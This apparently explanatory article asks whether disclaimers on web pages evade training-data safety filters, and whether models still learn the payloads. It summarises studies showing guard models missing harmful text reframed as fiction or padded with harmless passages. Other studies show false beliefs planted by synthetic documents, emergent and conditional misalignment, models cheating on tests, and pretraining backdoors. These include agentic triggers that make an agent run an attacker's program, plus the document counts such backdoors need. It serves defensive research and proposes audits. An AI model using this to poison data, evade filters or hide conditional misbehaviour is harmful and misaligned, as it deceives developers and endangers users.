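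The choice of model mattered more than the subject. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash caught 55% of the toxic pages, the smaller Gemma 2 caught 23%, and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%. The researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so the comparison favors GPT-4o. Still, a developer who runs a published prompt on a cheaper model can't assume it will work as well as reported.

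To rate pages more cheaply, the team trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on 253,000 pages labelled using the prompt. It caught 81% of the toxic pages in its own test set, but that set's labels also came from the prompt. If the prompt wrongly exempts some kind of disguised page, HarmFormer learns the same exemption, and the test counts its mistakes as correct. A developer who trains a small filter this way has to check it against human labels.

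Other rules for rating training text have similar gaps. *propella-1* (2026) describes a system for annotating training documents. The system puts historical discussion of sensitive topics under "mild concerns" and reserves its "harmful" label for text such as hate speech or the promotion of dangerous activities. That makes sense for most pages, but a page can explain a dangerous activity in detail without promoting it.

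*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 on which instructions for illegal or harmful actions score 5. The rater must give the highest score that applies instead of adding up points, so harmless text elsewhere on the page should not lower the score. But the rater's prompt also includes an instruction to consider context and tone, and a disclaimer can change both.

Rules about writing quality can also make a rater less sensitive to harm. In *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026), language models marked essays with and without a detailed marking guide. The guide brought their marks closer to those of human examiners, but it also significantly raised the marks that all but one of the models gave to harmful essays. A model asked to rate web pages for educational value could have the same problem.

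### The cost of trusting context

A filter has to consider context to avoid removing counterspeech, journalism and health advice, but attackers can then imitate the context it accepts. A filter that could perfectly recognise which pages were sincere could avoid this problem, but a weaker one may respond to an exemption for such pages by becoming more lenient towards all pages.

Chance and Chang (2026) observed this in *Policy Over Purpose* with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They ran eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs and had been annotated by at least five members of the relevant community.

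One of these was ShieldGemma, a Google model that reads a written policy and estimates the probability that a text breaks it. The researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the rise to the model flagging less after having flagged too much, and say it was no better at telling the two uses apart.

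At the other extreme, a moderation model called WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. A false claim of reclamation could not get text past it, but people who were sincere had their text flagged too.

The models in this study date from about 2024, and newer ones may interpret context better. But developers can't afford to run the best model on trillions of tokens, so the small, cheap models that Chance and Chang tested are a reasonable guide to what a training-data filter might use.

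### When the rater believes the page

Even without a written exemption, a language model may judge a text partly by what kind of text it appears to be. Most published tests of this involve guard models, which screen users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. These tests are indirect evidence about filters for web pages, but both kinds of system read a text and decide whether it is harmful.

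In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as news or as stories. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the answers were. Four safety models then judged the new versions, and the table shows the share of harmful answers each model missed.

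| Model | Original | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Rewriting harmful answers as fiction made three of the four models worse at catching them, while Llama Guard was almost unaffected. With only 50 harmful answers, one extra miss raises the miss rate by two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The rewriting also changed the harmful text itself, whereas an attacker can add a fiction label and leave the text unchanged.

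The researchers also put harmless text around the unaltered harmful answers. WildGuard, the most accurate model on the original answers, missed all 50. HarmBench, whose performance had dropped most on stories, missed no more than before. A filter that resists one kind of disguise can therefore fail completely against another, and its accuracy on ordinary text doesn't predict either result.

Added text can also sway a rater merely by sounding responsible. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to compare a chatbot's answer with a copy that began with an apologetic refusal and then gave the same answer in full. The correct verdict was a tie, but nine of the models clearly preferred the copy with the apology. On a scale from −100 (always choosing the original) to 100 (always choosing the copy), GPT-4 Turbo scored 97.

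When the researchers added a fake citation instead of an apology, no model chose the edited text clearly more often than the original, and several chose the original more often. The apology had much less effect when the models compared answers from two different chatbots, shifting the share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. Changing a filter's verdict is harder than changing which of two texts a model chooses, because a rater could judge a page with a disclaimer slightly safer and still score it far above the threshold for removal.

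*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often added text changes a guard model's verdict. Five guard models judged each of 6,795 harmful requests alone and then alongside five Wikipedia passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for the most consistent model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. In 72% of these changes, on average, the model stopped flagging a request it had flagged when judging it alone.

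With harmless requests, most changed verdicts went from wrong to right. The encyclopedia text therefore shifted verdicts towards "safe" for both harmless and harmful requests, which made them less accurate for the harmful ones. ShieldGemma's verdicts shifted the same way in response to the exemption, but here no policy had changed and the added passages didn't address whether the request was acceptable.

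Most of the effect appeared with the first passage, so simple dilution does not explain it well. If the models had been averaging, ten passages should have had a much larger effect than one. She et al. suggest that guard models may associate informative text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated.

Two easy remedies helped little. Making one model reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts on requests by about half a percentage point. Telling the five models to ignore the added passages made three of them change their verdicts less often, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

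### A matched-pair audit

These results vary so much between models that a developer can't tell from tests of one filter how vulnerable another is to disclaimers. The developer can measure this directly by running the same document through the filter with and without a disclaimer. Since nothing else differs, any change in the verdict comes from the disclaimer.

A useful audit needs some further versions for comparison:

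| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Harmful text alone | The filter's ordinary rate of false negatives |
| Harmful text with a disclaimer | The full effect of the disclaimer |
| Harmful text with unrelated text of the same length | The effect of dilution |
| Sincere text with its own disclaimer | The ordinary rate of false positives |
| The same sincere text without the disclaimer | How much honest authors depend on their disclaimers |

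The sincere texts should be real fact-checks, safety advice, satire and fiction. Without them, a filter that removes every page with a warning could get a perfect result.

The main figure to report is the change in the false negative rate:

Change = (documents newly kept − documents newly removed) ÷ all harmful documents

Suppose a filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful documents. With a disclaimer added to each document, it keeps 130 that it had removed and removes 30 that it had kept. It now misses 200, so its false negative rate has risen from 10% to 20%. The developer should also report that 160 verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving the rate the same even though the filter is unreliable.

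With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on that 10-point rise is about 2.4 points either way. With 50 pairs and the same proportions, it would be about 11 points, which is too wide to rule out that the disclaimer has no effect.

Warnings, satire labels, fiction labels and fact-checking formats each need a separate result. An average over all four could hide a serious weakness, as an average of the news and story results would have done for WildGuard. It also helps to separate instructions from false claims, because a disclaimer can change the right verdict only for false claims. For example, a clear rebuttal can turn a page of propaganda into a legitimate fact-check, which a filter would be right to keep. People should therefore relabel the documents after the disclaimers are added, without seeing the original labels, as they did for Eiras and colleagues.

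If unrelated text raises the false negative rate as much as the disclaimer does, the problem is probably dilution. This test is imperfect because the Wikipedia passages in the guard-model experiment influenced verdicts without mentioning safety. If the disclaimer has a much larger effect than the unrelated text, the developer can remove the exemptions from the rater's instructions and repeat the test. If the effect disappears, the exemptions caused it, but if it remains, that suggests the rater is accepting the disclaimer's description of the page.

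Running the pairs through the whole pipeline is better than testing the safety classifier alone, since text extraction may delete the disclaimer and a quality filter may score the text higher because of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* made a similar comparison between three published sets of poisoned text and their clean counterparts, and found that the share passing the filters never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. It did not vary disclaimers, but the same method would work for them.

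Their results also show why the audit should report the ordinary error rate alongside the change. DCLM's quality classifier scored 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. If a filter already keeps most of the harmful text, a disclaimer can't increase that share by much, and the small change would make the filter look more reliable than it is.

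Both the documents and the disclaimers should come from the web where possible, because Anthropic's researchers found that good results on generated test documents did not carry over to real training data. If the developer copies common disclaimers from existing pages, it also doesn't have to search for wording that beats the filter, and it can publish results by type without releasing the texts. However, the audit then measures only how the filter handles typical disclaimers. A determined attacker who can test a public filter without limit will find more effective ones, as the spammers did by sending test messages.

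## Judging whether a model learns the content despite the disclaimer

If the filters keep the page about growing a dangerous virus, along with its warning that nobody should try it, how much this matters depends on what the model learns from the page. A person who reads the instructions will know how to grow the virus even if they accept the warning. A propaganda article labelled as false is different, because a reader who accepts the label won't believe the article.

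### Knowledge, belief and behaviour

A model can learn three kinds of thing from a payload. It gains knowledge if it can give the information when asked, for example by listing the correct steps of a procedure. It gains a belief, in the sense used here, if it answers and acts as if a false claim were true. It learns a behaviour if it imitates conduct it has read about, for example by deceiving its operators as an AI system did in a story.

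A model could learn a procedure even if it fully heeded the warning attached to it. A model that accepted a label marking a claim as false would still learn the claim, but wouldn't repeat it as true. A fiction label indicates that the events didn't happen, but not whether the characters are good examples to follow.

Each outcome needs its own test. DFRLab got a Llama model to complete an RT article almost word for word, which showed that the model had memorized the text but not that it would present the article to a user as true.

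### What next-word prediction rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its total prediction error, called its loss. For a page that opens with a disclaimer, the loss is:

Loss = −log P(disclaimer) − log P(payload | disclaimer)

Training on the page raises P(payload | disclaimer), the probability that the model gives to the payload when the disclaimer comes first. But most users won't put a disclaimer in their questions, so the attacker usually cares about a different probability, P(payload | question). Training can reduce the loss by making the payload more probable everywhere or only after a disclaimer. Both fit the page equally well, so only experiments can show which happens.

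The mathematics does suggest when a disclaimer should have the most effect. The worse the model's prediction of a token, the harder training pushes the model towards that token:

Push towards the correct token = 1 − probability the model gave it

The push is 0.99 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1%, but only 0.10 if it gave 90%. A disclaimer that made the payload easy to predict would therefore leave the model with little to learn from it, but most disclaimers don't do that. A notice that the next paragraph is false doesn't reveal which false claims it will contain. If the paragraph gives the wrong oven temperature for a cake, the model still has to learn the number.

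The disclaimer's position also matters because a model predicts each token only from earlier ones. A disclaimer at the end of a page can't affect the model's predictions of the text above it. At most, the note at the bottom of the Russian article about Mariupol would teach the model that such articles end with such notes.

All this favours the attacker when the harmful text is a set of instructions. A warning barely helps the model predict quantities, temperatures or the order of the steps, so the model has to learn them from the payload. Even if the model learned to produce the steps only after a warning, a user who wanted them could type one.

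A disclaimer is more likely to work when the text makes a false claim. Training data contains many pages in which a phrase such as "it is a myth that" introduces a claim and a correction follows, so a model can learn the claim as something that people wrongly say. But if a one-line disclaimer precedes 500 words of confident assertion, nearly all the text the model learns to predict is confident assertion.

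Whether a model learns a behaviour from text depends a lot on whom it associates the behaviour with. A base model learns to predict what murderers say in crime novels, but this doesn't make the finished assistant murderous. A fiction label might help the model associate bad conduct with villains rather than itself. It might help less if the villain is an AI assistant, though this is a guess.

### How deeply a model believes a planted claim

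In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in models and measured how deeply the models believed them, to develop a tool for AI safety research, not an attack. For each claim, they described in detail a world where it was true, then had a language model write 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of text.

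The 24 claims varied in plausibility. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were believable but false news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

The researchers used three kinds of test:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim when it is only indirectly relevant? After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
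- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a challenge? They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Does the model process the claim as it processes true statements? They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to the planted claims.

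The models usually passed the tests of generality and robustness, except when the claims were absurd. They used the claims in practical tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. An ordinary model that was given the claim in a prompt also used it, but often abandoned it under pressure. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model was not really persuaded.

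The probe results were more mixed. An ordinary probe classified most of the planted claims as true. A stricter one, which the researchers trained on planted truths and planted falsehoods in a smaller model, still identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the false news about events after the model's original training data ended. The researchers add that a probe may detect a quirk of the training documents, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents the claim as false.

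Belief in the absurd claims was inconsistent. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text, so a single question is a poor test of belief.

### Labelling the documents as false

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on documents and chats with disclaimers. In the table, "plausible" covers the subtle errors and the false news about events before the model's training cutoff.

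| What they added | Effect on absurd claims | Effect on plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying the document was false | Weaker belief | Little or none |
| The same sentence, plus a list of the false parts | Weaker belief | Little or none |
| A statement that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Weaker belief | Little or none |
| A label in training chats saying the information was false | Weaker belief | None |
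| An instruction in documents to pretend the claim was true | No belief | Weaker belief on one test |
| The same kind of instruction in the system prompt of training chats | No belief | No belief |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before a conversation. The researchers removed the disclaimers before testing the models.

The labels marking documents as false failed even though they were much blunter than a satire notice in a website's banner. The one-sentence label even said the document was meant to make models believe something false. When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily found the label and recognised that the documents were false. The researchers suggest that the model either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway.

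This is good evidence that a label at the top of a page can fail to stop a model from learning a plausible falsehood as fact when the rest of the page argues for it. It is much weaker evidence about sincere fact-checks, because the labelled documents supported the claim throughout, whereas a real fact-check usually repeats the claim briefly and then rebuts it.

An instruction to pretend worked far better than a label. The researchers attribute this to the model learning the claims as part of a role, which left its ordinary character unchanged. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the answers easy to predict, since the system prompt in the chats contained the full description of the false world and the model could copy the details instead of memorising them. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the label that listed the false parts also summarised the claim, and it had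 little effect on plausible claims.

A later experiment also put false facts in a prompt above the training documents. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained this way held the beliefs more firmly than models that had only read the facts in a prompt, but gave way more easily in long arguments than models trained on documents without the prompt. The prompt may not explain this second difference, because the models trained with it saw only 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for those trained without it.

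In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a short, meaningless tag before each synthetic document and didn't train the model to predict the tag. This made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but didn't much weaken its belief in the claim. When they also trained the model to predict the tag, belief fell on some tests. In ordinary pretraining on web pages, a model learns to predict the disclaimer along with the rest of the page, so it may associate the payload with the disclaimer more closely than these main experiments suggest.

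### Whether the source looks reliable

A propagandist might worry that a model will discount a disreputable website. Slocum and colleagues cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that models may learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable. If so, a disclaimer might lead a model to discount the page it appears on.

Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect by rewriting their documents. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version, and used invented names or no names in others. None of these changes made a difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

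Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly had much more effect than making them look more realistic. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model will ignore a false claim just because the documents look amateurish.

These results are compatible with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because the two studies appear to concern different situations. Slocum and colleagues describe the earlier work as a study of training data that contains conflicting claims. In their experiment, all the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so there was no conflict between reliable and unreliable sources. Text from the open web often does contain such conflicts, at least on subjects that reputable outlets cover.

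### The same code with an innocent reason

Context had a much larger effect in experiments on behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to give users insecure code without warning them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad misbehaviour did not appear in a control experiment where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The innocent reason apparently changed what the model learned about how to behave, even though its answers still contained security flaws.

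Later tests showed two limits to this protection. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational reason. The educational models also sometimes gave misaligned answers on other subjects when a system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model didn't do this when given the same prompt, so the educational models weren't simply following an instruction.

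Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, confirmed this with GPT-4.1. The model trained with the educational reason behaved well in standard tests but was significantly misaligned when questions contained cues from its training prompts. The educational reason had made the bad behaviour conditional on those cues.

Ordinary features of the training data can become cues in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that deliberately included a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

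Further training on good examples can hide such behaviour without removing it. The researchers took models they had trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled their coding data. This matters for the last of the attacker's four conditions, because a clean result after post-training may mean only that the test prompts lacked the right cue. A disclaimer could become such a cue and act as a backdoor that the attacker may not have intended.

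### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect deliberately. When useful training examples also show some unwanted behaviour, the developer adds a prompt during fine-tuning that asks for or describes that behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

In one demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, which the prompts hadn't mentioned.

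The method also reduced emergent misalignment. A system prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly lowered the rate of broad misbehaviour after training on three datasets, including the insecure code. The models still learned the narrower habits in the data, such as writing insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings. In one, they trained a small base model, Qwen 2 7B, on cheating answers to programming problems, which passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Adding an instruction to cheat during training made the model cheat less afterwards. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it learned code syntax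 and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat in general.

Both groups link how well the method works to how strongly the prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on Spanish answers should change the model little. To test this idea, Tan and colleagues taught a model that an invented character, Bob, speaks Spanish. They then found that "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. The result was weaker for Alice, a similar character who wrote in capitals.

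Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, the base model in the cheating experiment, none of the prompts caused cheating before training, but they still reduced it afterwards. So predictability is only part of the explanation for inoculation.

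An inoculation prompt also differs from a typical disclaimer because it says that the assistant will or should do something bad, while a disclaimer warns the reader not to. If the model interpreted the warning literally, it would predict text without harmful instructions, and the payload would be more surprising. But if merely mentioning a hazard made the model predict hazardous text, the warning would work more like an inoculation prompt.

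A little evidence suggests that mentioning the subject can be enough. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model instructed to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the rise, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds in general did not. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that prompts with the opposite meaning to an inoculation prompt could bring back misalignment. These results suggest that a model may learn to associate behaviour with the words of a disclaimer more than with its meaning.

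The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on excessive agreement with users, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. Preliminary tests in two settings suggested that inoculation may weaken with more training. Two of the six models they tested also became more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. A developer can choose a prompt and test it for these problems, but cannot control the wording of disclaimers on the web.

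### Adding hazardous lines to protect text

*Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) seems at first to show that disclaimers can stop learning altogether. Zhang and Sun wanted to help people publish text without AI companies training on it. They put a short passage, which they call a disclaimer, before each training question. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions with and without these passages and measured how many test questions it answered correctly.

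| Question set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained with added disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 41.5% |
| FreshQA | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.3% | 26.5% |

These losses are large, but the added text isn't a disclaimer in the usual sense. The researchers asked another model for severe legal and safety notices, but their printed example is an announcement of a list of ways to create acid rain, followed by a lead-in to a harmless question about rubbing an old lamp. The example contains no statement that the answer is false.

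Zhang and Sun argue that the hazardous line activates the parts of the model that handle refusals. Training then makes the model use those parts even for ordinary questions, so it refuses or answers badly. To check this, they copied the affected layers into a normally trained model. That model then failed on the training task too, but its performance on unrelated questions was largely unaffected.

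It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from a failure to learn, because the comparison doesn't include the model's scores before fine-tuning. The training may have damaged abilities the model already had. The researchers note that someone could use the method for sabotage.

They also acknowledge that the effect depends on the model having safety training. A base model has had none during pretraining, so there is little reason to expect a line labeling the text hazardous to stop it from learning the content. An ordinary safety warning on a web page is even less likely to do so.

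### Do the results conflict?

The table compares the main experiments. All of them used fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Where the context was | Main models | Outcome measured | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, false labels | Mostly inside the documents | Llama 3.3 70B | Belief | Weakened only absurd beliefs |
| Slocum and colleagues, pretending in chats | System prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Belief | Prevented belief |
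| Educational code | User's request | GPT-4.1 in later tests | Behaviour and coding habit | Made broad misbehaviour conditional, kept the coding habit |
| Tan and colleagues | System prompt | GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 | Behaviour | Reduced it without the prompt |
| Wichers and colleagues | Mostly user's request | Mostly 2 to 8 billion parameters | Behaviour and skill | Reduced bad behaviour, kept most of the skill |
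| Zhang and Sun | Before each question | Mostly Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | Greatly reduced them |

The clearest apparent conflict is that labelling plausible claims as false did little to stop models learning them, while inoculation prompts often worked well. This is probably partly because the two methods were meant to prevent different things. A few words can fully describe the habit of answering in Spanish, but not all the details of a false story. An inoculation prompt therefore makes the unwanted behaviour much easier to predict than a label makes the false claim.

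Where the context appears also matters, but it isn't enough on its own. Instructions to pretend worked better in chats than in documents, which suggests that models treat prompts differently from document text. Yet labeling plausible claims as false failed even in chats. Unlike the labels, the instructions to pretend gave the model a reason to produce the claims.

Predictability may also explain why the labels weakened absurd beliefs. A model would assign a low probability to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and a higher one after a notice that the document is false. A believable news story is already fairly predictable, so the notice changes little. This explanation fits the results, but Slocum and colleagues did not test it.

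Model size doesn't seem to resolve the conflict. Inoculation worked on both small models and GPT-4.1. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. But the training documents had no labels calling the claims false, so the comparison doesn't show whether disclaimers affect larger models more. All these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may connect a label to the text below it more reliably.

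Across the experiments, the framing of the training examples fairly consistently affected a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. An innocent reason or an inoculation prompt could stop a bad habit from spreading while the model kept the skill in the examples. Zhang and Sun's results are the exception, but their method apparently works by provoking refusals. For dangerous instructions, a developer should therefore assume that a warning offers almost no protection. None of these experiments tested a hazardous procedure under an ordinary safety warning, so this conclusion rests partly on reasoning about how next-word prediction works.

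### From fine-tuning to pretraining

An attacker who publishes web pages is trying to influence pretraining, but these experiments all started with models that had already finished it. The results could overstate or understate how much a model would learn during pretraining despite the disclaimer.

A fine-tuned assistant has already learned the meanings of "false", "fiction" and "pretend", and it has a usual character that it can distinguish from a role. A model early in pretraining has neither, so it may learn a payload before it can interpret the disclaimer. Later in pretraining, the model can interpret the disclaimer but still lacks the assistant's character. The explanation that false beliefs become part of a role, and not of the usual character, is therefore harder to apply to pretraining.

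Other differences make belief less likely in pretraining. Half of the documents in the main Slocum experiments supported a single false claim, and nothing in the synthetic half contradicted it. A payload in pretraining data would be a tiny part of the whole, and other pages might correct it. The training data would also include honest examples of the same kind of disclaimer, from which the model could learn what such labels usually mean.

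A model can learn accurate details from text with a warning, and this result is the most likely to carry over to pretraining because the model has to predict those details at either stage. The false-label result may plausibly carry over too, but the size of the effect could be very different. Inoculation may partly carry over. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding descriptive tags during pretraining improved models' behaviour, so context can matter at that stage too. Zhang and Sun's method is the least likely to carry over because it needs a model with safety training.

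### Measuring how much a disclaimer protects

A developer can test this with small models, using harmless invented facts instead of real propaganda or weapons instructions. The cleanest design is to train several copies of the same model from scratch on identical web text, changing only the planted documents. One copy gets no planted documents, one gets the payload alone, one gets the payload with a disclaimer, and one gets the payload with unrelated text of the same length, as in the filter audit.

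For each outcome, the share of learning that the disclaimer prevented is:

Protection = 1 − (score with disclaimer − clean score) ÷ (score without disclaimer − clean score)

Suppose the clean model gives the false answer 5% of the time, the model trained on the bare payload 65%, and the model trained with the disclaimer 50%. The bare payload raised the rate by 60 percentage points and the disclaimed version raised it by 45, so the disclaimer prevented 1 − 45 ÷ 60, or 25%, of the learning. This formula is useless if the bare payload barely changes the rate, because the model then learned too little for the disclaimer to prevent.

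The developer should calculate this separately for knowledge, belief and behaviour. An invented recipe can test knowledge of a procedure, an invented news event can test belief, and a harmless habit of a fictional assistant can test behaviour. The belief test should include indirect questions and challenges, because a model can repeat a claim in one setting and contradict it in another.

Each test should also be run twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts that resemble the disclaimer. If the payload appears only with the disclaimer-like prompts, the model has learned it conditionally, which is much less serious for propaganda than for dangerous instructions.

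## Working out how much text an attack needs

A single page about growing a virus would probably teach a model very little, so an attacker has to get enough pages through the filters to have an effect. Researchers used to state this amount as a percentage of the training data, but developers train larger models on more text, so the same percentage means more planted text. 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, while 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb is 15 billion.

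Large models are fairly safe from someone who controls a few websites if an attack's success depends on the percentage of training documents that are planted. If it depends on the number of planted documents, a larger training set offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to put them.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the gibberish experiment that Anthropic ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to test this. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. The rest were smaller models trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered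 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how surprising each token of a text is to a model. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The researchers tested no numbers in between, so the minimum for this attack could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

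The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens in total:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a 600-million-parameter model. That share was more than 20 times as large as in the larger model's data, but the effect was about the same. If the attack had required 0.1% of the larger model's data, the attacker would have had to plant about 620 times as much text.

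A second backdoor gave a similar result. The researchers took a partly trained public model, Pythia 6.9B, and continued its training with documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch to German on more than 80% of prompts containing the trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number fell to 20 when the researchers made the model's parameters change more with each example. So the number needed depends on the training settings as well as the behaviour, and 250 is not a universal threshold.

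The result also may not extend to current models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because what an attacker needs stays nearly constant while developers collect more web text. This is plausible for simple backdoors, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

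### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues had done so earlier, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using more planted text. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers.

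They tried four attacks, each making up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 100 million tokens:

- In the gibberish attack, a trigger made the model produce random characters.
- In the prompt-stealing attack, a trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could include private instructions.
- In the jailbreak attack, a trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.
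- In the belief attack, which had no trigger, the model was meant to favour certain products or factual errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

The first, second and fourth attacks had measurable effects after post-training, but the jailbreak did not. Models with the jailbreak backdoor often became incoherent when they saw the trigger, but they were no more likely than clean models to give unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, because the models were trained for only 5% as long as the full version of the model they copied.

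The researchers tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of the data (about 1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This roughly agrees with the later experiment, where 168,000 tokens (100 documents) failed and 420,000 succeeded, though the two teams built their documents differently and measured success at different stages.

A more serious backdoor can survive too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack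 as successful if any attempt included the harmful command.

With the more effective type of planted text and a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Post-training didn't remove the largest model's backdoor, and the success rate with the natural trigger was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

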